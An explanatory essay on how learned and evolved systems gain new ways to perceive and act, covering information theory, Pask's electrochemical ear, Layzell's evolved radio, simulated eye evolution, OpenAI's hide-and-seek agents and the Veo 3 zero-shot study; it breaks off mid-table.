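# How Learned AI Systems Acquire New Capacities to Perceive and Act

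## What counts as a new capacity to perceive or act

Veo 3, a video generator that Google released in 2025, can outline the objects in a photograph when a user asks in words. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google never trained it to do this.

Engineers used to program a machine's perceptual abilities separately, writing one program to find edges and another to read print. With systems that learn, people choose a design, data and a score to improve, and training determines which abilities the system acquires. Training sometimes produces abilities that nobody asked for. Researchers study these in robotics, computer vision, language modelling and artificial evolution, but they often use the same words for different things, so comparing their evidence requires some definitions.

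A capacity is something a system can reliably detect or do under stated conditions. A single success is not yet a capacity.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a large arithmetical function with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers to improve a score called the training objective. For a language model, the score usually measures how well the network predicts the next word of a text. For many image and video generators, it measures how well the network removes noise added to a picture. Neither objective directly rewards finding outlines, but a network will presumably restore a noisy picture of a dog better if it internally represents where the dog ends and the grass begins.

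A learned representation is the internal encoding of inputs that a network forms during training. In the online text *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a transformation φ turns the input x into a new description φ(x), and a weighted sum turns that description into an answer. An engineer can write φ by hand, but in deep learning, training finds φ and the weights together.

Sensors are the parts of a system that take in signals from its surroundings, and effectors are the parts that act on those surroundings. A robot's camera is a sensor, and its gripper is an effector. A chatbot has both in a looser sense, since its input channel accepts text or images and its output channel produces words or commands that other software carries out.

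A zero-shot test gives the system an instruction, with no worked examples of the task and no further training. Wiedemer and colleagues describe the instruction as replacing both the extra training and the task-specific output parts that engineers would otherwise add. "Zero-shot" describes only how researchers ran the test. The system may still have seen the task before, because a training set gathered from the web may well contain many examples of it.

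Researchers use "emergent" in two ways when writing about language models, according to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Some mean a sudden jump in ability as models grow. On a test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Others mean any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses the word in nearly the second sense, for behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The second sense is more useful for sorting cases. In this sense, a capacity is emergent if it is present after training although nobody programmed it and the training objective does not specify it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

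Krakauer and colleagues would accept neither use as it stands. They point out that in physics, emergence means that a system can be described in a new and shorter way that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. This does not require a jump. They would call a capacity emergent only if good performance came with new, simplified representations inside the network. That is a reasonable demand, but testing it requires examining the network's internals as well as its performance. Whatever the definition, they add, a learning system extracts its structure from a complicated environment, so much of the explanation for an emergent capacity may lie in the data.

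### Three ways to extend a system's range

A system's effective range is the set of facts it can use, or effects it can bring about, with its current sensors, effectors, learning and tools. There are three ways to extend it.

A system can gain a new capacity to perceive or act in three ways. The first is new hardware. An infrared camera lets a robot detect a warm body in the dark, and a gripper lets it lift a cup. The second is learning to do more with the same hardware. A robot's camera may already capture pictures of ripe and unripe fruit, and with more training its software can tell them apart. The robot can also learn a new grasp with its old gripper. The third is using a movement or a tool to extend what the system can sense or reach. A robot can turn its camera to see behind a box, a chatbot can query a search engine, and a robot arm can use a stick to reach further.

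How a tool should be classified depends on what it returns. A thermometer read over a network provides information about the world that the program lacked. A calculator only processes information the program already had, so it belongs with new distinctions drawn from the same signal.

The difference matters because more training can produce a new distinction only if the signal contains the information needed to make it. No amount of training will let a system see the back of a box in an ordinary photograph. Information theory can define this limit exactly for perception. It is less useful for action, which is usually measured by how often the system brings about the intended effect.

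### Available and usable information

Let Y be some fact and X the signal that reaches the system. Before the signal arrives there is some uncertainty about Y, which the mathematician Claude Shannon's entropy H(Y) measures in bits; a fair coin toss carries one bit. The signal may reduce the uncertainty to H(Y|X). The difference is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

and this is the available information: what the signal contains about the fact, whether or not the system can extract it.

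Now let T be anything that the system computes from X without taking another look at the world. The data-processing inequality states that

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing a signal can preserve or lose information about Y, but it cannot add any. *Information mechanics* (2026) applies this result, the data processing inequality, to a perceiver whose internal states depend on observations, which in turn depend on hidden causes in the world. The internal states cannot contain more information about the causes than the observations do. This holds for both brains and neural networks. The inequality limits only what the incoming signal can contribute. A system can still use background knowledge, because what it learned in training about how signals relate to facts is part of the predictor in the mathematics.

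On this measure learning to perceive looks impossible, or at least pointless, because the raw pixels already contain everything that any later stage could. What changes is how much of it a limited system can get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned that idea into a definition. They begin with a predictive family, meaning the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor gives probabilities for the possible values of Y and pays a log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one costs nothing. Then

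usable information = (best expected log-loss without seeing X) − (best expected log-loss after seeing X),

where "best" means the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach, or approach. The family must allow the observer to ignore X, which keeps the quantity from falling below zero. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information.

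Encryption shows how much the two measures can differ. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could recover the plain text from it. But for a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, while the decrypted text may have plenty. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. The violation is possible because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't limit a measure defined for a restricted observer.

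The dependence on the observer has practical consequences. Designers of "fair" representations try to remove an attribute such as race or gender by training until an adversary network can no longer recover it. Xu and colleagues tried this on three standard datasets. The resulting features mostly hid the attribute from the type of adversary used in training, but networks of other types could recover it. The same caution applies to the simple predictors that researchers use to read a network's internal state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a great deal of information about a property in a nonlinear form, while a linear predictor can recover very little of it.

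*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent measure that does not depend on a particular fact Y. Epiplexity is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but a limited one gains by learning about the moving shapes they produce, and so may extract more structure than the generating program contains. This helps explain how plain data can teach a network unexpected things. Finzi and colleagues warn, however, that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any specific task. The measure of Xu and colleagues is better suited to deciding whether a system can detect a given fact. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026)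 notes that the order in which data arrive can also change what a limited learner extracts from them on a fixed computing budget.

### A worked example with two bits

The smallest case that shows the difference uses two fair, independent coin tosses, a and b, each recorded as 0 or 1. The task is to predict their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | XOR | product ab | a + b − 2ab − ½ |
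|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

To someone who has seen neither bit, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing both bits determines it, so together they provide exactly one bit of information about the XOR.

Suppose the predictor is linear. It multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the score into a probability with the S-shaped logistic curve. For any choice of weights, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0). Predicting XOR requires low scores for the first pair and high scores for the second, which is impossible when the totals are equal. Weights that reduce the loss on some inputs increase it at least as much on the others. The best the predictor can do is answer "50%" every time, for a loss of one bit. It could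 do equally well without the input bits, so its usable information is zero.

With the product ab added to the representation, the score in the last column is a weighted sum of a, b and ab, and its sign is right in all four rows. As this score is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, the loss approaches zero, and the usable information approaches one full bit. The product is computed from a and b, so it adds no outside information. A network can form it with a single hidden unit that outputs a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Yang (2025) notes in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* that one hidden layer is enough to represent a close approximation to any function, but this does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

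Suppose instead that the sensor delivers only a. The XOR is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of a, so a carries no information about it. By the data-processing inequality, neither does any representation built from a. A larger network or longer training would not help. The system needs to obtain b through a second sensor, a movement or a tool.

In most real cases, nobody can state exactly how much information an input contains about a target, such as how much a photograph contains about the weight of the objects in it. Shannon information is also hard to estimate for signals with so many dimensions. If a predictor beats its no-input loss on fresh data by more than chance would explain, the input contained information about the target. But a failure could mean either that the information is absent or that this family of predictors can't extract it.

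### Four questions to put to any claim

In a 2023 demonstration, the philosopher Raphaël Millière typed a program for computing the 83rd Fibonacci number into GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT. The model returned the correct result, although it had no built-in means of running code. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* presents this as an ability that went beyond the model's training.

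The model might have been repeating the 83rd Fibonacci number from its training data, since the number is easy to find online. Millière also asked for the number directly and got a wrong answer, which counts against plain recall. But the model may still have trained on similar programs written out step by step, and outsiders can rarely check this because developers seldom list what they trained on.

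The same score can look impressive or poor depending on the baseline. Millière's direct question served as one baseline, and other candidates are chance, an earlier version of the system, a specialised program or a person. On XOR, a score of 75% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the rule "answer 1 if either bit is 1" also scores 75%, because it computes OR instead of XOR and the two agree on three of the four rows of the table.

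Reliability also matters. Wiedemer and colleagues use "ability" generously, treating any success rate above zero as a sign that a model has one, and reserve "reliably" for rates close to one. Many researchers report pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, which makes unreliable systems look good. A system that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts at each task will reach about 89% at pass@10. Other researchers confirmed Millière's result with GPT, but found that it no longer held when the calculations became too complex.

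Finally, the success may have another explanation. It may come from a component other than the one under study. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a separate tool for running code. Millière's demonstration did not use this tool; if it had, it would have shown little about the language model. Google's service for Veo passes each request through a language model that rewrites it, and for some puzzles the rewriter may supply the answer. In other cases, the system relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the test, and fails when the cue is removed.

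These questions test one capacity at a time. Flexible perception is a larger claim. As a working definition, it serves new tasks, stays accurate when conditions change, adjusts to altered sensors and seeks missing information. A network that computes XOR perfectly from two wires does not yet have any of these abilities. If one wire comes loose, the network will keep producing answers, half of them wrong, and do nothing to recover the missing bit.

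## Experiments where selection or competition produced new ways of sensing and acting

The XOR network had no way to replace a lost input. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who studied control and feedback in machines and living things, tried to build machines that could grow a new input for themselves. His work was the first in a line of experiments in which the designers set a goal, or only the rules of a world, and selection or competition produces the ways of sensing and acting.

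### Pask's electrochemical ear

Pask's device was a dish of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt in acidic solution, with small platinum electrodes and a power supply that could deliver only a limited current. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes how iron came out of the solution and formed a thread where the most current flowed between electrodes. The thread conducted better than the surrounding liquid, so later current tended to follow it. A thread that carried no current dissolved. Because the current was limited, the threads competed for it. Each thread grew slender side branches, most of which dissolved, while the branch on the path of greatest current survived.

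The network also had a crude memory. When the experimenter redistributed the current among the electrodes, a new network slowly began to form. When he restored the original distribution, the old network tended to grow back. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the more quickly it returned.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut sections out of some threads and watched them regrow. They then chose sound as a disturbance that nothing in the device had prepared it for. They connected one or more electrodes to instruments that measured the cell's electrical response, and hung a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street. The reward was more current, which let the threads grow more without specifying what they should grow into. A structure that happened to respond in the desired way therefore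 received the current it needed to persist, and Pask told Beer that the device was "growing an ear."

In later experiments Pask grew a network that responded to a tone of 50 Hz (cycles per second) and, after further training, could tell it from a tone of 100 Hz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the training time as about half a day. Nobody had assigned any part of the dish to detect sound. Pask also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity. The threads' growth is sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, so any of these could become an input if it affected the reward.

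Beer, writing more than forty years later, could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell. Bird and Di Paolo say that they lack clear information about the experimental details and know of no independent replication. Their account does not explain how the microphone's signal reached the cell. A microphone already turns sound into electricity, so if the cell received an electrical signal, the threads learned to respond to a pattern of current rather than to sound. The cell itself would have sensed the sound if vibrations shook the liquid directly. The two test tones, 50 Hz and 100 Hz, also match the frequency of British mains electricity and its first overtone, so anyone who repeated the experiment would have to rule out electrical interference. Without trial counts or error rates, it is hard to tell whether Pask had produced a reliable capacity or a few striking successes.

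### Cariani's taxonomy of adaptive devices

Pask's device became the main example in a theory of how machines could acquire new senses. Cariani (1998) divides a robot or an organism into sensors, effectors and a coordinating part that maps what the system senses onto what it does, and asks which of these parts experience can alter. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, sets out the resulting taxonomy in three levels.

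| Kind of device | What experience can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | Nothing | Most production-line robots |
| Computationally adaptive | How sensor readings lead to actions | A robot that learns which objects are too heavy to lift |
| Structurally adaptive | The sensors, effectors and controller as well | Pask's ear |

The robot in the middle row was a Khepera, a small research robot whose standard form has eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. With a gripper attached, it learned to tell liftable objects from heavy ones by size alone. This distinction was new to the robot, but it came from fixed sensors. Bird and colleagues compare a system's perceptual primitives, the basic distinctions it cannot derive by combining others, to the letters of an alphabet. The Khepera combined primitives it already had, as letters combine into a word, whereas a structurally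 adaptive device can add new primitives.

Cariani argues that only structural change adds primitives, because sensors determine which distinctions a system can make about its surroundings. A trainable classifier can at best separate what its input features distinguish. If the features lack information that a task requires, no computation on them can supply it, so someone, usually the designer, has to add a new feature. A device that could do this without the designer would have what Cariani calls a degree of "epistemic autonomy".

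This is close to the data-processing inequality, and to that extent it is hard to dispute. But Cariani's illustration of it does not distinguish adding information from making existing information usable. He plots two classes of objects on two features, where no straight line can separate them, and then adds a third feature that makes them easy to separate. The product *ab* did the same for XOR without a new sensor. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that artificial-life researchers have not settled whether a purely computational process can generate new primitives. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether a newly computed feature should count as a new primitive.

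For Cariani, new sensing could come from new organs, instruments such as Geiger counters, exploratory actions such as poking an object, or new detectors inside a nervous system that pick out previously unused properties of the incoming signal. His only artificial example of building an entirely new sensor was Pask's, and his biological example was the immune system, which keeps producing varied antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader.

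### Circuits that exploited their surroundings

Artificial evolution produced the next examples. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and produces the next generation by mixing and randomly altering the better designs. Engineers usually score the designs in simulation, but in the 1990s Adrian Thompson, and later Paul Layzell, scored physical circuits.

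Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, using a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections a computer can rewire. According to Bird and Layzell, the circuit did this on a small corner of the chip, without the timers or resistor-capacitor networks that a conventional design would need. It relied on an analogue property of the silicon, possibly stray capacitance, which changed the delays inside the circuit according to the input frequency. Thompson had chosen the input signal, so this was a new use of existing hardware, not a new sensor.

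Layzell wanted an oscillator (a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal) that ran at 25 kHz without capacitors to set its timing. He built an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect any plug-in components in any combination. For this experiment the components were ten transistors. The algorithm set the switches, and a converter measured the frequency of the circuit's output.

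Steady oscillation in a network of transistors requires precise operating conditions that almost never arise by chance. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary runs, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for any output at all, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and *k* a constant that converts frequency to voltage. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio rewards steadiness, so a circuit whose highest frequency was twice its lowest would receive half the credit for frequency. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit scored only *a*, which prevented mains hum from earning credit as oscillation.

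Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, their output was weak, about 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from personal computers in the laboratory. The signals earned good scores because they were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds that each measurement lasted.

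To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The evolved circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as the aerial and connected them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. As support for this explanation, Bird and Layzell report that when somebody brought a hand close to one of the circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high, and that it fell if the person was earthed. This confirms that the input was very sensitive, but not that the signal came from the computers. Bird and Layzell report no trial in which they switched the computers off or moved them away, and they introduce the radio explanation with "it seems".

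In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as an electrical path to ground. Unplugging the oscilloscope stopped them. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed that the oscilloscope had been providing this path.

Bird and Layzell call the radio circuit a novel sensor and only the second device, after Pask's ear, to have constructed one in a way comparable to nature. That fairly describes how the circuit arose, but it is less clear whether the circuit could perceive anything. It was scored on producing a tone, and it produced a poor one by amplifying a tone from an outside source. Nobody tested whether its output could reliably indicate a fact about the room, such as whether a computer was on. The algorithm found a signal that the experimenters had not provided, but the circuit used it only to score well on a lenient fitness function.

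Bird and Layzell name three conditions for selection to produce a new sensor. The device must be situated in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed functional roles, and those parts must be sensitive to a wide range of environmental influences. Pask's threads began as raw material with no function. Layzell's transistors could work outside their usual operating ranges, and his switches and circuit board became working parts of the radio. Evolution has reused parts similarly in animals. A bone that supported the gills of fish later came to support the jaw, and then became part of the mammalian ear.

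The same freedom makes the results fragile. Replacing the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron. They would start again, with the iron on or off, only if the computer reset the circuit's switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that can specialise because their habitats are very stable. An engineer who wanted a dependable circuit would have to vary the transistors, surroundings and starting conditions during evolution, and might then lose some of the odd solutions that made the method interesting.

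### Evolving eyes in simulation

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because a programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor and simulates only the parts of the world that seem relevant. Evolution can then use only the interactions that the programmer included. A simulation of Layzell's laboratory, for example, would have contained no radio waves unless somebody had thought to add them.

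Simulation lets researchers rerun evolution with one thing changed. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved the eyes and behaviour of simulated agents together to study why animals have such different eyes. An agent's genome specifies the number, position and field of view of its eyes, their light receptors, pupils and lenses, and the capacity of its neural network, allowing more than 10²⁰ configurations. Agents do not inherit what earlier networks learned. Each learns its task from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), and its performance then influences which genomes shape the next generation.

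Tiwary and colleagues began with agents that had one eye and one light receptor, and gave them one of two tasks. In the navigation task, an agent had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. In the detection task, it had to pick out a "food" sphere from similar-looking "poison" spheres. Evolution could add or remove eyes and receptors and move the eyes around the body.

The navigating agents first evolved many single-receptor eyes spread around the head, like the compound eye of an insect. Around generation 15, many of them began to evolve fewer eyes with more receptors in each, and they ended with seven widely spaced eyes of four receptors each, covering 135 degrees in total. These eyes resemble the unusual "eyelets" of strepsipterans, a group of insects. The detecting agents ended with two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 receptors. They lost side vision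 but gained the ability to tell objects apart at a distance.

This is good evidence that the task caused the difference, because the populations started from the same simple eye and Tiwary and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds. The exact designs are less certain, because they differed between the published version and the January 2025 preprint. In the preprint, the navigating agents ended with eight eyes of five receptors each, covering 270 degrees. The set-up also differed. For example, the starting eye's field of view was 100 degrees in the preprint and 45 in the published version. The contrast between many coarse eyes and two sharp ones appeared in both versions.

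When Tiwary and colleagues allowed the optics to evolve, lenses appeared. A simple eye without a lens can sharpen its image by narrowing the pupil, but then it admits less light. A lens lets the eye form a sharp image through a wider opening. They also found that task error fell as a power law with both visual acuity and neural network size, meaning that each further reduction in error required a proportional increase in these resources. As one would expect from the data-processing inequality, a larger network could not make up for poor acuity.

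Whether any of these agents gained a new sense depends on perspective. The programmers wrote the receptor, the lens and the rules of light into the simulation, and evolution only arranged them, so in Cariani's terms the alphabet stayed the same. Yet a detecting agent with 450 receptors receives information about the spheres that its one-receptor ancestor did not, and within its world this gain is as real as a new camera would be for a robot. Bird and Layzell anticipated this argument but were not persuaded. They held that a device constructs a novel sensor only when it determines for itself which of the world's countless disturbances will serve as a stimulus, and that choosing from a finite list does not qualify. Their criterion is sensible for judging novelty in the history of sensors, but the agent's own gain in information is more relevant when measuring what a given system can detect.

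### Competition in a game of hide-and-seek

New behaviour can also arise when sensors and effectors stay fixed and only the opponents change. In the best-known case, an OpenAI experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019), teams of simulated hiders and seekers played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grip objects and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. No part of the score rewarded touching a box or a ramp.

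Both teams learned by reinforcement learning, and their strategies went through six phases:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. The hiders used the preparation time at the start of each game to build a shelter from boxes.
3. The seekers pushed ramps up to the shelter and climbed in.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, and then rode the box across the arena to the shelter.
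6. The hiders locked all the boxes as well as the ramps before they hid.

Each team's success created a new problem for the other, producing a sequence of harder tasks that nobody had to write. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum. The box riding surprised the researchers, who had not realised that their environment allowed it. Agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulation let them do this even when they were not standing on the floor, so an agent on top of a box could grip the box and move it around.

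The seekers had found an effect that the programmers of their world had overlooked. This qualifies Bird and Layzell's argument, because a programmer can write every rule without knowing everything the rules allow. But the ride depended on a quirk of the simulated physics. On a real floor, a person standing on a box cannot move it forward by pushing on themselves, so the skill would be useless to a robot.

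Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything about objects that would carry over to other tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents pretrained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups at locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in a particular order, and placing boxes according to a plan. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting objects. At building a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score as the agents that started from scratch but learned a little more slowly.

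The shelter result is the most informative because the hiders had practised building shelters. Six rounds of invention in one game gave the agents only a modest head start on other tasks. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game for further training to separate them easily. Someone who had watched only the game could easily have thought the agents understood boxes much more generally than they did.

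### Evolution without explicit rewards

The hide-and-seek agents invented tactics to win a game whose scoring they did not choose. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed the score. The work comes from Harvard's Kempner Institute, whose own report, John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, presents it as an early demonstration that intelligent behaviour can emerge without teaching.

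The agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells and need water, energy and a material called biomass. Each has a small neural network without memory. An agent that has collected enough can reproduce, and its offspring receives a copy of the parent's network with small random changes. Only these changes alter the networks, so an individual does not learn during its life. An agent that runs out of a resource soon loses health and dies, leaving whatever it was carrying where it died. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

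The clearest results come from Bejjani and colleagues' test of a compass in a "beach" world, with water along one side and dry land on the other. They compared agents that could sense only their own state and the contents of their own cell with agents that could also sense which way they were facing. In a typical run without the compass, agents wandered onto land, could not find their way back, and died there. Their bodies gradually moved the biomass out of the water, and the population went extinct after about 185,000 steps. With the compass, the same decline began, but at around 150,000 steps some agents began travelling inland to eat and then returning to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

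Bejjani and colleagues counted this "mining" as having emerged when the free biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. Populations with a compass met this criterion in all four runs at each grid size of 256 by 256 cells or larger. Populations without one met it much less consistently. Small worlds were less reliable because their populations often died out early. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explained to John that something harmful is less likely to wipe out a larger population early on, so useful behaviour has time to become established.

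The comparison is good evidence that the compass made the behaviour possible, because populations with and without it faced the same kind of world. In two further terrains, an island and an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and mining emerged in all four runs in each. No such rule works around a lake or a channel, and mining emerged in two of the four runs with the lake and three of the four with the channel. The agents had probably evolved something like "when short of water, head west", which makes real use of the compass but is much simpler than finding one's way.

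In another experiment, Bejjani and colleagues gave some agents a view of the surrounding 7 by 7 cells and the ability to attack. These agents moved less and ate more than blind agents, and their populations were larger and steadier. They attacked rarely but had a kill rate of about 75%, which could be a sign of skilled predation. However, some blind populations also had high kill rates, apparently because their members were so crowded that an attack could hardly miss. The researchers acknowledge that such confounding factors make the cause hard to determine. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that vision improved foraging than that it produced hunting.

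"Without rewards" also needs a qualification. Bejjani and colleagues wrote no reward function, but they decided that reproduction consumes biomass and that movement consumes energy and water. According to Walsman, agents that are better at gathering resources reproduce more. Those rules favour foraging about as surely as a score for foraging would. The designers did not specify how the agents should forage or whether they should use the land at all.

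### What the designers supplied

Novelty is easy to document in these experiments. Layzell asked for an oscillator and got an amplifier, and no one at OpenAI had asked for box riding. How surprising a result is depends partly on how carefully the designers thought about their set-up beforehand, so surprise is a poor measure of how much a system has gained. It is more informative to ask where the new sensor or action came from and whether it still works when conditions change.

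The physical experiments have the stronger claim to have produced new parts. Layzell's parts list did not include a radio receiver, whereas in the simulations every receptor, compass and gripping action was there from the start or on the list of permitted changes. The simulations are more reliable. Tiwary and colleagues and Bejjani and colleagues could repeat their runs, remove a sensor and compare the outcomes, while Pask's ear has no known replication and Layzell's oscillators could depend on a soldering iron. None of these experiments produced a sensor that its designers did not anticipate and that was also shown to work in a second laboratory.

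A simulation may be limited by how it encodes its agents as well as by its physics. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) evolved agents in a simulated chemical medium with no fitness function. The agents kept evolving, but their complexity reached a ceiling. Letting them secrete chemicals that altered their surroundings did not raise it. Complexity began to increase progressively only after Sharma replaced the genome's fixed alphabet with a network that generates the agent's structure. Structural complexity is not perception, and these agents did not have to detect anything in particular. Still, the result suggests that a simulated population may lack novelty because of how its agents are encoded rather than because selection is weak.

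Few researchers have followed Pask and Thompson in working with physical hardware. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of making real changes to a robot's sensors. Most studies of "sensor evolution" instead let an algorithm choose the type, range and position of sensors from a library the designer provides. This can still be worthwhile. In one study Braccini reviews, the fittest robots evolved when both the sensors and the controller could change, and evolution left some available sensors unused even though using them carried no penalty.

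Braccini's own proposal is a compromise in which a robot has many broadly sensitive sensors, such as one that registers electric fields across a wide band of frequencies, and an adaptive network searches for useful ways to interpret their readings. He has not yet tested it on a robot. If it worked, the robot could come to use signals its designer had not singled out, without growing new hardware.

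## Tests that prompt image and video models for tasks they were not trained on

Braccini's robot would look for new uses for the readings of sensors it already had. Similarly, what image and video generators learned in order to produce pictures may also help them with unplanned tasks, such as finding edges, separating objects or judging distances. Researchers test for this by giving an already trained generator a picture and an instruction, then checking what it draws.

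### How a generator could come to see

Training a network to remove noise favors representing outlines, as in the example of the dog on the grass. Training it on video favors representing motion and depth as well. In a noisy video of a cyclist passing behind a tree, for example, the parts of the bicycle move together, nearer things hide farther ones, and the front wheel reappears on the far side of the trunk shortly after it disappears. A network that represents edges, objects, motion and depth can use these regularities to remove noise, and should score better than one that treats each patch of pixels separately.

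That makes such representations likely but doesn't prove they exist. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that a model may also produce coherent videos by learning surface patterns in its training data, without learning any general principle.

A prompt can make a video model's internal encoding visible. The model takes a photograph as the first frame and generates later frames that follow the text, so the experimenter describes a video in which the answer appears. To test edge detection, Wiedemer and colleagues asked for all edges to turn into black outlines and for the objects to fade away until only the edges remained on a white background. An ordinary program can then compare the outlines with a correct edge map. If the outlines are wrong, either the network does not distinguish edges or the prompt failed to elicit that ability.

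### The Veo 3 study

Wiedemer and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they were testing their own company's product. They released the study in September 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They first wrote in the abstract that the results indicate that video models "are on a path" to becoming general vision models, but weakened this to "may be" in the ICML version.

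The study covers 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 came from 62 qualitative tasks. Veo 3 attempted each task twelve times, and the researchers themselves judged whether it succeeded. The other 17,640 videos came from seven quantitative tasks, on which the researchers compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

Veo 3's results on the qualitative tasks varied widely. It removed noise and blur in all twelve attempts, although noise removal is the one task on the list that resembles its training. It outlined edges in eleven attempts and marked the tip of a branch in seven. It correctly coloured a black-and-white photograph and made numbered bubbles pop in the right order only once each. Another task was to show a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to retrieve it in eleven of twelve attempts, but something passed through the glass in ten of those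 eleven.

The researchers tested edge detection on 50 photographs with hand-made edge maps. The score combines the share of drawn edges that are correct with the share of true edges that the model drew, and 1 is perfect. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on the best of ten attempts. Veo 2 scored 0.57, and a specialised system scores 0.90. Veo 3 lost some points for drawing real details, such as foliage and tyre treads, that the annotators had left out, but it also missed cracks in the road and the lettering on a car.

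Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to each object. The test used 50 easy photographs, each with one to three large objects. The score is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap, divided by the total area the two masks cover. Veo 3 averaged 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background and 0.66 when it asked for white, again with the best of ten attempts. Nano Banana, Google's image editor, scored 0.73. The scoring is lenient because it pairs each true object with the best-fitting mask and does not penalize extra masks.

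The object extraction task was close to a counting test. Each of the 54 pictures showed one to nine animals, and the models were prompted to line them up on a white background. A program then counted the separate shapes in the last frame. Veo 3 got the number right at least once in ten attempts on 93% of the pictures, and Veo 2 did so on 63%.

In the mazes, a red circle had to slide to a green one. A program tracked the red circle from frame to frame and rejected any video in which it crossed a wall or the green circle moved. The figures below are percentages of mazes solved, with Veo allowed ten attempts.

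| Maze | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Pro, maze as text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, maze as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
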